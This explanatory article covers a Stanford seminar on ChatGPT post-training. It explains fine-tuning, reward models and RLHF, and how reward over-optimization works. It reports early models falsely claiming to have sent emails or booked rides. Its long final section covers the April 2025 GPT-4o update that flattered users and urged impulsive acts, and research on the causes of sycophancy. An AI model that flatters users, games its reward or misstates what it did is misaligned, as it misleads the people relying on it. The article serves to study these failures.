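# Barret Zoph and John Schulman's Stanford talk "ChatGPT and the Art of Post-Training"

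## The seminar, its surviving record and the training it described

"ChatGPT and the Art of Post-Training" was a seminar about how OpenAI built its chatbot, ChatGPT, and trained it to behave as an assistant. John Schulman and Barret Zoph, who had worked together on ChatGPT at OpenAI, gave it at Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) on 28 January 2025, from noon to 1:15 p.m. People could register to attend in person or on Zoom.

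A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. The "post-training" of the talk's title covers all the training after that, which turns the pretrained model into an assistant with a particular way of behaving. It is necessary because predicting text and following instructions are different tasks, a point made early in a UC Berkeley lecture (2026). A pretrained model given a question may well continue with more questions, since many documents are lists of questions.

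Stanford HAI's announcement, *ChatGPT and the Art of Post Training* (2025), has a four-sentence abstract. The speakers planned to start with the history of ChatGPT, from the initial prototypes to a large product and research effort. They would then discuss the technical and operational difficulties of post-training and some of the solutions. The difficulties were fine-tuning the model for conversation, dealing with "alignment issues" (roughly, cases where the model does something other than what people want), and making the system work for a very large number of users. They planned to end with open problems in ethics, factual accuracy and the model's understanding of context.

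The abstract lists a broad range of topics for a 75-minute talk, without specifying which ethical considerations the speakers had in mind or what they thought stood in the way of accuracy. It does not name sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. Speakers write abstracts beforehand, so this one is weak evidence of what Zoph and Schulman went on to say.

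### The speakers

Schulman cofounded OpenAI. Stanford HAI's biography, *John Schulman*, credits him with leading the creation of ChatGPT and with co-leading, from 2022 to 2024, the post-training team that developed models for ChatGPT and for OpenAI's API, which gives outside developers access to the company's models. The biography switches to the first person halfway through, so he probably wrote it himself, but Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview from May 2024, also introduces him as the person who led ChatGPT's creation. Before ChatGPT, he helped develop PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm.

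Zoph's part is less clear. Stanford's announcement lists him as "VP of Research (Post-Training) at OpenAI", which matches the subject of the talk but doesn't show what he did on the first version of ChatGPT and what he did later.

The title was also out of date. Axios reported in February 2025 that Zoph had left OpenAI the previous September, four months before the seminar. Stanford gave Schulman's affiliation correctly. He had moved from OpenAI to its competitor Anthropic in August 2024 and did not announce his departure from Anthropic until February 2025. Neither man worked for OpenAI at the time of the seminar, so they were not speaking for the company. Their inside knowledge of ChatGPT's training presumably ended in the late summer of 2024, well before the sycophantic update of April 2025 that a later section discusses.

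Both then joined Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati launched in February 2025. Zoph was chief technology officer and Schulman was chief scientist. Zoph returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Schulman was still chief scientist in a 2026 interview, according to Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from John Schulman*, a compilation of Schulman's public remarks.

### What survives of the talk

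Stanford's event page links to no slides or video. The Zoom registration page, Stanford HAI's *HAI Seminar with John Schulman & Barret Zoph* (2025), now shows only the title, the date and a notice that the webinar has ended. Schulman reportedly posted the slides on X in early 2025, but a search in December 2026 found neither the slides nor a recording. This account of the seminar therefore relies on the event pages and the abstract. The explanation of training below comes from university lectures, a textbook and OpenAI's published statements, and the speakers may have explained it differently.

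The talk had drawn notice beyond the room by 17 February 2025, almost three weeks after the event. *LLaDA* (2025), that day's issue of the newsletter AI News, mentioned "Schulman and Zoph's latest talk on post-training" among the notable items of a slow news day, alongside two new StepFun models and a pair of very hard benchmarks. The issue's headline was about a diffusion-based language model. The date would fit slides that had just gone online. The mention is a single line and doesn't describe the talk's contents or merits.

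Little further public discussion of the talk has been found. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, is probably the person most likely to have discussed the slides in public. His early 2025 post *Character training* covers the part of post-training that shapes a model's personality and manner of answering. It refers readers to Schulman's comments on the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models are meant to behave, but does not cite the seminar. A few months later, Lambert (2025) quoted Schulman in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* on who should judge a model's answers, again without connecting the remark to Stanford. Buteau's compilation draws on several of Schulman's interviews and on his Berkeley lecture about truthfulness, but omits the Stanford talk. No courses that teach from the slides, or critics who dispute them, have been found.

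The gap is unfortunate because first-hand descriptions of this work are scarce. In his post on character training, Lambert argues that post-training inside companies differs considerably from what academic papers and open models show. He guesses that for every public test of a model's behavior, a leading laboratory has ten or more finer-grained tests of its own. The outline of the method, however, is public and well understood.

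### How post-training works

In a passage that Lambert quotes, OpenAI says it takes a pretrained model, fine-tunes it on "ideal responses written by humans or existing models", and then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. In the textbook version of that last step, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to give answers that the second model predicts people would prefer.

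Supervised fine-tuning comes first. It trains the model on prompts paired with example answers. At each position in an example answer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training makes the token in the example more probable. The mechanism is the same as in pretraining, but the set of texts is much smaller and more carefully chosen. This stage mostly teaches form. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, from an online textbook on these methods, describes the model as learning to reply in a question-and-answer format, and often to repeat specific sequences of tokens.

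Imitation is limited because the training signal measures how far the model departs from the example at each token, and a factual error may be penalized no more than a harmless rewording. The data also does not show which of two fluent answers is better.

Preference data supply that information. A rater, who may be hired or a user of the product, sees two or more answers to the same prompt and records which is best. Ranking is efficient because putting four answers in order gives six pairwise comparisons. UC Berkeley's lecture recounts that OpenAI relied on about 40 hired raters for InstructGPT, the 2022 system that preceded ChatGPT. In the InstructGPT study's own evaluation, which Buteau summarizes, people preferred the answers of a post-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. This result applies to the kinds of prompt in the study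 and does not show that the smaller model knew more.

Forty people cannot judge the enormous number of answers a model produces during training, so the developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, the score r. A standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which the alignment lecture from UC San Diego sets out, connects scores to choices:

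P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose answer A scores 1.2 and answer B scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so the reward model predicts that raters will pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. A single score has no meaning on its own because the prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would also give 73%.

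Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices more probable, with larger corrections for choices it had rated less likely. If the rater picked A, which the formula had given a 73% probability, training widens the gap between the scores, with a correction proportional to the remaining 27%. If the rater picked B, the correction pushes the scores the other way and is proportional to 73%. Over many thousands of comparisons, the scores settle where they best fit the raters' choices.

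The formula assumes that every answer can be placed on a single scale. If half the raters like short answers and the other half like long ones, the best fit gives short and long answers the same score, just as it would if none of the raters cared about length.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because it combines this step with the human comparisons. The assistant writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This step uses no example answers, so the model can learn ways of answering that no human demonstrated.

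Left alone, this process would drag the model toward whatever the reward model happens to score highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which is usually the one that came out of supervised fine-tuning. For an answer y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximize is

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm is zero and nothing comes off the score. If training has made the answer twenty times likelier, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.3 points. UC San Diego's lecture gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model near the sort of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety,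 where the model might otherwise collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

(PPO, Schulman's algorithm, has a brake of its own, which limits how far the model moves in any one update. The penalty is a different thing. It measures the whole distance from the starting point, which many small updates can add up to.)

The effect of β is easiest to see in a toy case. Suppose A and B, with their scores of 1.2 and 0.2, are the only possible answers, and the starting model gives each of them half the time. The objective has an exact solution, in which the ideal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. With β at 1, the trained model gives answer A 73% of the time, the same proportion in which raters prefer it. With β at 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1, more than 99.99%. More than a quarter of raters preferred B, but the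 model now almost never gives it. Real training never reaches the ideal solution, and real models choose among far more than two answers, but reinforcement learning with a weak penalty still turns mild majorities into near-uniform behavior.

Developers can also reward correctness directly when a program can check the result, as with a sum or code that must pass its tests. The RLHF Book's lecture treats this as a further stage that improves performance on such questions. Most of what makes an assistant pleasant, tactful or honest in conversation cannot be checked this way, so developers rely on the score learned from human comparisons.

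### The score as a proxy

Developers want good answers, but a reward model's score only predicts what raters would like, based on a finite number of choices by particular people. The method works because the score and the quality of an answer usually agree, but optimization is very effective at finding answers where they don't. Among thousands of candidate answers, the one with the top score is likely to be good, and it is also more likely than the others to be overrated. As training pushes harder for high scores, a larger share of the gain comes from such errors.

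Stanford University's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture*, notes from a class by the researcher Archit Sharma, defines over-optimization as the state in which the learned reward keeps rising while quality, as people would really judge it, stalls or gets worse. For example, if raters choose longer answers because they tend to be more thorough, the reward model can learn to score length highly. Early in training, the assistant's answers improve as they become more thorough. Later, it can raise its score just as much by padding them, which gives readers less for their time. The notes also list answers that become wordier, more deferential or more list-like without becoming more correct, and say that a model can learn to agree with the user in the same way.

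Developers cannot detect this problem from the score, because the score itself is faulty. They need another check, such as having people judge new answers from the current model or running tests not used in training. If they find the problem, they can stop training earlier, raise β, or collect new comparisons of the model's current answers and retrain the reward model on them.

These remedies work best when the reward model predicts its raters' preferences incorrectly, as when it gives high scores to padding that people would reject if they saw it. But the raters can also be wrong, even when the reward model predicts them perfectly. They may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, or praise to useful criticism. More comparisons of the same kind will not fix that, and training with a more accurate reward model will only make the assistant reproduce the raters' mistakes more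 closely.

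## What the speakers said about building and steering ChatGPT

The slides are missing, so the fullest first-hand account of the work is in two interviews that Schulman gave while he was still at OpenAI. In 2022 he spoke to Robin Chauhan on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning. They discussed the project that ChatGPT grew out of, but not ChatGPT itself. In May 2024 he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast. The interviews cover much of what Stanford HAI's abstract lists, but they don't show how Schulman presented this material at Stanford, and Zoph took part in neither.

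### From WebGPT to ChatGPT

GPT-3 convinced Schulman that this line of research would change everything, though GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had not. He told Patel that he and his team switched to working on language models after GPT-3. He told Chauhan that GPT-3 had far more knowledge than any person but would produce "plausible sounding nonsense" if given the wrong prompt.

WebGPT, which Schulman and colleagues described in a 2021 paper, was an attempt to make such a model more truthful by connecting it to the web. OpenAI had tried something similar years earlier in a project called World of Bits, where the program worked from the image on the screen, but gave up because it was far too early. WebGPT worked with text alone. The model ran searches, clicked links and saved useful passages, then issued a command to stop browsing and wrote an answer citing them. At the start nobody on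 the team knew whether this would work, because the web is full of finished texts but has few records of people carrying out a task step by step. The team began with trivia questions, where web search improved accuracy fairly easily, and moved on to long answers to questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five.

The citations helped with training as well as helping readers. The questions ranged over science, history and current events, and raters often knew nothing about the subject, but they could check whether a cited passage supported the answer. This let the team collect useful preference data on hard questions, but a single comparison might take a rater half an hour, and the training used only one bit of information from it, which answer was better. The team also collected separate ratings for qualities such as coherence and factual accuracy, but using them barely improved the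 results, which Schulman called frustrating.

The team moved from question answering to chat because people want to ask follow-up questions, and the model may need to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous. They built the next version, which was conversational, on GPT-3.5, which finished training at the beginning of 2022.

Chat was something of a side project at OpenAI. The main reinforcement learning effort went into instruction-following models like InstructGPT, which outside developers were already using. Schulman told Chauhan that he was not a core contributor to InstructGPT and mostly helped with the reinforcement learning infrastructure. When GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, the first fine-tuned versions also used the instruction-following methods. Schulman told Patel that their best answers were so good that people forgot about chat for a while, but the models also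 made things up and sometimes produced "pretty unhinged outputs". His team kept working on the chat model and eventually mixed the chat and instruction data.

The chat model was unexpectedly good at helping with code. The team played down browsing, which had been the whole point of WebGPT, because GPT-3.5 already knew so much. Schulman was also struck by how much fairly simple methods could reduce made-up answers, which many people considered a basic flaw of language models.

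Schulman thought chat worked better because the task was easier to define. Instruction-following models had to continue a text in a helpful way, which is vague for both the model and the people writing or judging the examples. Most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so the chat format gave raters a clearer standard, and the model ended up with a more coherent personality. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is loose. Schulman compared ChatGPT with an instruction-following model that OpenAI released shortly before it, which was good at poetry but worse at facts and at knowing its own limits. The two models may have differed in more than the format of their data.

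Patel asked whether anyone could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman thought an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have come fairly close, but not with a single round of training on human-written answers, because even excellent ones are hard for a model to fit. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, or reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used.

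OpenAI tried the chat model on friends and family before releasing it to the public in November 2022. Schulman told Patel little about how the launch went, but he did describe what came after. By May 2024, Patel noted, the current GPT-4 had an Elo score about 100 points above the original version's. Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons and follow the same formula as a reward model's scores, on a different scale. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time:

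1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 0.64

Schulman credited most of the gain to several changes in post-training. OpenAI had improved the quality and quantity of its data, changed the kinds of judgment it asked raters for, and repeatedly released a model and collected new data on it. Having many users helps with that last step. InstructGPT's developers had already used prompts that people typed into OpenAI's website, with a notice to users, to collect preference data and for reinforcement learning.

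### Failures and their repairs

Schulman was not very worried about random disagreement among raters. He told Chauhan that a large, noisy set of comparisons can be as good as a smaller clean one because the errors tend to cancel out. Biases that raters share remain, and he gave the example of their preference for longer answers, which makes the assistant wordy.

The direct remedy is to tell raters to reward brevity. That adds another rule to the raters' instructions, which for WebGPT had already grown unwieldy as the team kept adding advice for particular situations. It also doesn't address another cause Schulman raised with Patel, which is that training mostly judged one message at a time. A short reply that invites a follow-up question looks incomplete beside one that covers every possibility, even if the short reply would lead to a better conversation. Judging whole conversations would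 correct this but make training harder, because the reward would arrive only at the end and the developers would need to work out which messages had earned it. Schulman had told Chauhan in 2022 that OpenAI's existing method could not handle such cases without changes.

The right length for an answer can depend on how it is displayed. Schulman pointed out that people who watch it appear word by word want it to get to the point, while people who get the whole text at once may not mind skipping parts of it.

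The fix he described in most detail was for false claims about what the model could do. When users asked early versions to send an email or call an Uber, the model would say it had done so, because post-training had taught it to act like a helpful assistant. The team wrote examples in which the model explained that it lacked the ability. Schulman recalled needing only about 30, even mixed in with all the other training data, and said the model also learned to disclaim abilities that the examples did not mention.

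He mentioned no drawback, but one presumably appeared later, since an assistant with new tools has to stop denying that it can use them. A bad example would also be dangerous, because the mistaken lesson could spread just as far. Schulman saw similar generalization across languages. A model fine-tuned only on English usually behaves well in Spanish, though it sometimes answers a Spanish question in English.

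Supervised fine-tuning can make a model more likely to make up facts. Robin Jia explains why in lecture slides that cite an earlier talk by Schulman. If a training example asks when the US Declaration of Independence was signed, the answer probably appeared many times in the pretraining data. Jia's birthday probably never appeared there, but training on an example that asks for it still makes the model more likely to state a date, so the model learns to make one up. The person writing the examples can't easily avoid this, because they don't know which facts the model learned in pretraining.

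Schulman thought reinforcement learning had more potential here because it can reward true answers rather than the imitation of a style. The model would also need some estimate of how likely it was to be right. He told Chauhan that pretrained models are well calibrated when predicting a single token, meaning that about 80% of the predictions they give 80% probability are correct. Whether this extends to whole statements was a separate question, but he thought the models contained the necessary information.

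The cost of this remedy shows up in a simple calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses c points. A model with probability p of being right expects p − (1 − p)c points from answering, so answering pays only when

p > c / (1 + c)

If errors carry no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty c of 1, it should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with c at 4, only when it is more than 80% sure. The stricter rule prevents many false statements, but it also stops the model from giving answers it is 70% sure of, seven in ten of which would have been right. Either rule works only if raters recognize wrong answers, which is why WebGPT's citations were useful.

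Schulman was least certain about why ChatGPT and its competitors wrote in the same style, with formal prose, many bullet points and frequent use of the word "delve". He suggested that some hired raters were pasting their tasks into a chatbot and submitting its answers, so that companies were unintentionally training their models on one another's output. But people also like bullet points and long, structured answers, and he couldn't say how much of the style came from quirks of training and how much from real preferences. OpenAI was trying to make the writing livelier, which goes against the preference data if users really do prefer the old style.

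### One default model for everyone

Most people use ChatGPT with its default personality. In his 2025 post on sycophancy, Lambert sees this as a structural problem because one default model has to serve very different people and purposes. He adds that staff at leading labs may overlook the problem because many of them use carefully written prompts or special versions of the model. The people he talked to said that those who train model behavior are more concerned about how permissive to be on sensitive topics.

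OpenAI set out its own answer in the Model Spec, first published in May 2024. Schulman described it to Patel as weighing the interests of the user, the developer whose app the user may be in, OpenAI and the rest of humanity. As a rough rule, the model should do what users and developers ask, without imposing opinions on them, until this interferes with other people's happiness or way of life. Schulman wanted to avoid a model that helps one person harm another, but also one that is paternalistic because it refuses too much. The rule leaves the line between them unclear, and he acknowledged that OpenAI had to decide when interests conflicted. The document works through difficult cases because the team wanted something more usable than "nice sounding principles".

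Schulman said that reward models capture subtleties people would struggle to put into an instruction manual, though he guessed that a fairly long document could cover most of what a large set of comparisons contains. Written rules and preference data can also be used together. He told Chauhan about Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot whose raters looked at one aspect of an answer at a time. Its developers trained separate reward models for particular rules and then combined them.

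Who the raters are strengthens the argument for written rules. Schulman compared OpenAI's raters to people who do odd jobs on freelance sites such as Upwork. Raters of science and technical answers were more often in India and other low- or middle-income countries, while raters of English writing were more often in the United States. He considered them skilled, in some cases at least as good at the task as the researchers and much more careful. They are still a particular group of people, and although users can't see whose taste they are getting, they can read the Model Spec and object to it.

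The document also lets outsiders tell a deliberate choice from a mistake, which is one reason Interconnects argued in February 2025 that every leading laboratory should publish one. It doesn't show how well the model follows the rules, though. In his textbook chapter *Crafting Model Character and Products*, Lambert points out that a company could put great effort into following a mediocre specification or very little into following an excellent one.

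Personality is a further problem. Schulman described a pretrained model to Chauhan as something like an ensemble of everyone who has written on the internet. It continues a post from a rowdy investing forum in that style and a *New York Times* article in quite a different one. Post-training narrows this range, and the resulting personality depends on the instructions. Schulman expected OpenAI's instructions to produce something safe, uncontroversial and "a bit corporate". A narrow range makes the assistant predictable, but people will not all like the same personality. Lambert thinks companies should be free to choose a default as long as they make it easy for users to get a different one.

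### Character training in public

Unlike any outsider, Schulman could connect a problem to its cause and its fix, as he did with the 30 examples. But he gave that number from memory, and he gave no figures for how often the false claims occurred before and after. Both interviews cover only the cases that he or his interviewer thought to bring up, and he too was guessing about style. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the work from his descriptions.

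Lambert complained about this lack of public evidence in the Interconnects post on character training. On 15 February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Lambert thought it felt more different from the previous version than any other intermediate update he had seen from any company. The new version was more cheerful, used more emojis and kept referring to his past chats, including his dog's breed. He liked it, but OpenAI had documented almost none of the change. He suggested that the company might be unable to measure such differences precisely, might be moving too fast to write them up, or might not want competitors to copy the character.

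Anthropic had said a little more about its own method. Amanda Askell, who works on the character of the company's model Claude, said in a podcast interview that she wrote down a trait and had the model generate relevant questions. The model then wrote several answers and ranked them by how well they fitted the trait. This ranking replaced human preference data, though Anthropic also said researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behavior.

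The first open implementation came in November 2025 with *Open Character Training*, a study led by Sharan Maiya. Lambert (2025), a coauthor who advised the project and so is not a neutral judge of it, describes the method in *Opening the black box of character training*. The researchers wrote a "constitution" for each of 11 characters, made up of first-person statements about the character's traits, and then trained existing open models in two stages.

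In the first stage, a different model, GLM-4.5-Air, answered prompts with the constitution in its context, while the model in training answered without it. The researchers paired the answers, treating GLM's as preferred and the others as rejected, and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. In the second stage, they used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on its own writing, in which it explained itself or talked through various scenarios with the constitution in its context.

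To measure the results, the researchers trained a classifier to predict which of the 11 characters had produced an answer. It identified the intended character more often after character training than when the character was only described in the prompt or when the researchers used activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations while it writes. Character training also affected which traits a model chose. When the researchers told a model to adopt one of two traits without saying which, a model trained to be "loving" favored gentle and harmonious traits, while a "depressing" one leaned toward demanding or blunt ones.

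The classifier measures how recognizable a character is, not whether people like it or it gives good advice. An exaggerated character might even be easier to recognize. Lambert says the method needs more work and that the team used it because no established tests existed.

His main conclusion is that it is easy to give a model a character but hard to get exactly the intended one, because data meant to produce a certain personality can go wrong in unexpected ways. Schulman similarly attributes wordiness to raters who meant to reward good answers but rewarded long ones. The study's models, data and code are public, so other researchers can look for such errors. Few had done so by mid-2026, when Lambert still described character training as largely unexplored in public research. It was not known how much character training worsens a model in other respects, or how much it improves users' ratings.

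## Sycophancy in ChatGPT and in experiments

Stanford HAI's abstract does not mention sycophancy, and the slides are missing, so what they say about it is unknown. The closest thing to a statement from either speaker is a remark by Schulman that Lambert quoted on 4 May 2025, a week after OpenAI began withdrawing a sycophantic version of ChatGPT. Developers can have either the person who wrote a prompt or someone else judge the answers, and Schulman called this choice "important and understudied". He thought sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, especially if that person is a user of the product.

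Lambert introduced this only as a "recent point", so Schulman may have made it at the seminar or in reaction to the news about ChatGPT.

### Who judges the answers

A plausible mechanism is that people who show the model their poem, business plan or side of a quarrel have a stake in the verdict, unlike a stranger reading the same exchange. The lines that Lambert quotes don't explain the mechanism.

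Take an invented example. A prompt asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer praises the plan and the other points out the flaw. Suppose 60% of the people who write such prompts prefer the flattering answer, but only 40% of outsiders do. If a share p of the judges prefers flattery, the Bradley–Terry formula fits their choices with a score difference of

r(flattering) − r(corrective) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

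This is ln(0.6/0.4), or +0.41, when the prompt writers judge, and ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41, when outsiders do. The prompts and answers are the same, but training pushes the model in opposite directions. With a weak penalty for drifting from the starting model (β = 0.1) and a starting model that flatters half the time, the ideal model would flatter 98% of the time if the prompt writers judged and 2% if outsiders did. If the two groups were mixed equally, it would be as likely to praise a bad plan as to warn about it.

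The example assumes that outsiders are harder to please with flattery, which may not be true, particularly if they can't see the flaw either. Among prompt writers, a hired rater who makes up a business plan for the task also has less to lose than a user about to put savings into one, which may be why Schulman singled out users.

Asking the prompt writer still makes sense, because they know best what they wanted. Outsiders can't tell whether an explanation cleared up the writer's confusion or whether a letter to a landlord had the right tone, so they have to guess, and may judge an answer by how thorough it looks.

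Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Schulman's question as one researchers have yet to settle, and also points out the practical obstacle that conversations have to continue in real time. If somebody else chooses between the answers, the person chatting has to wait for that choice before replying. The person chatting could judge whether an answer was useful and an outsider whether it was correct, but somebody would still have to decide how much each judgment counts.

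### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on users' judgments of its responses to their own prompts. The company began releasing the update to GPT-4o on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem from 2 May, the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert gives the example of a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", which the model called "incredibly powerful".

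By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The update had combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a person from earlier chats) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company also said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers.

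This can happen even if the main signal does not change. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the main signal scores a corrective answer 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1 point higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the corrective answer leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. If its weight falls to 60%, the corrective answer trails by 0.1 points, and training begins to favor flattery. OpenAI's post-mortem does not give the real weights.

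Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This would be unusual, because each rating judges one answer rather than comparing two. He suspects that the new reward was too easy to over-optimize. His intuition is that reinforcement learning with several rewards improves whichever is easiest to increase.

The update generally looked good in OpenAI's usual automated evaluations. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares the results. But OpenAI's A/B tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so this one probably had the same bias as the reward it was supposed to check.

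Some expert testers who tried the model felt it was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company followed the users' reactions rather than the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

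OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, try some versions on volunteers first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward.

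Several critics considered that the main omission. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Zvi Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to use such feedback only to assess models, never to reward them. He quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that a model does little harm by cheating on a reward for solving math problems, but will learn to manipulate users if its reward is based on user metrics. Mowshowitz also wanted the expert testers to have a veto, and acknowledged that OpenAI's new launch rules gave them a form of veto.

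Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and retreated only because of the backlash. He disagrees and blames errors in training and measurement. OpenAI had made its training more complicated faster than it improved its tests. It had perhaps hundreds of measurements to look at before the launch, and it trusted them over a few people's unease. Lambert adds that the people who train model behavior at the leading labs aren't thinking about keeping users hooked. He bases this on conversations with them, which outsiders can't check.

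Much of this is compatible with the criticism, since a company can train a model to flatter people without meaning to. The main disagreement is about the remedy. Lambert faults OpenAI for training on user data "without sufficient controls in place", which suggests that better controls could make it acceptable. Shear thinks the reward should not come from users at all. Training with a thumbs reward while measuring sycophancy throughout would be one way to test whether controls are enough, but OpenAI reports no such run in its post-mortem.

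The incident fits Schulman's remark but doesn't confirm it. OpenAI changed several things at once, called its diagnosis an "early assessment" and gave no results for the same update without the thumbs reward. Even if that reward was the cause, thumbs data differs from ordinary preference data in other ways, since it comes only from people who bother to click and rates a single answer. John Pressman, another commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes, complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether this was a deployment mistake or something much worse.

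### Looking for the cause

Researchers could test Schulman's idea directly by showing the same answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to outsiders, training one model on each group's choices, and comparing the two models. No such experiment has turned up, but several studies test parts of his explanation.

An early study, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of writing task. Sharma and colleagues also found that answers in existing preference data were more likely to be preferred when they matched the user's views, and concluded that sycophancy was "likely due in part" to such preferences.

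But agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, accounted for this by using a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three sets of human preference data on whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer sided with the user. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

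| Dataset | Who judged | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, asked to judge as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website for comparing models | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Chatbot Arena's voters are ordinary users judging answers to their own prompts, and they favored agreement most strongly where the user's moral claim was wrong (last column). This seems to support Schulman, but the three datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to judges. The crowdworkers, who were supposed to put themselves in the prompt writer's place, showed only a small gap on the same kind of claim.

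Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the overall preference for agreement as weak. In all three datasets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% is close to the 60% in the invented example above, which was enough to produce near-constant flattery. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agreeable answer may often have won because it was correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even then, a model could learn more broadly that agreement is rewarded.

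The same team trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps, using an AI judge in place of people. The researchers picked 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. The judge's grading instructions emphasized a value in some runs and suppressed it in matching runs. Emphasizing the value raised inappropriate agreement by 2.95 percentage points compared with suppressing it. Randomly drawn values moved the results in both directions. A judge's standards can therefore make a model more sycophantic, but the effect here was modest even with values chosen to produce it.

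Training for a pleasant manner can do similar harm. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared models before and after training for warmth. In an analysis that adjusted for differences between models and test sets, warmth training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.60 percentage points on the original questions and by 10.98 points when the user also stated a belief. Most of the 10.98-point increase was therefore a general loss of accuracy, and the other 3.38 points were associated with the user's belief.

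Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, doubt that preference data is the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. The three tests measured whether a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it adopted the user's opinions, and whether its advice protected the user's self-image. Training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average.

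Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training, since every model already scored at least 92% as high after supervised fine-tuning as it did after preference training. On the advice test, for example, SmolLM3 went from 41.2% after pretraining to 76.6% after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 74.2% after preference training. But the pattern depends on the kind of sycophancy. Supervised fine-tuning made all three models less likely to give up a correct answer under pressure. OLMo 3 became much more likely to echo opinions only in its last training stage, which rewards answers a program can check and raised its score from 81.8% to 93.5%.

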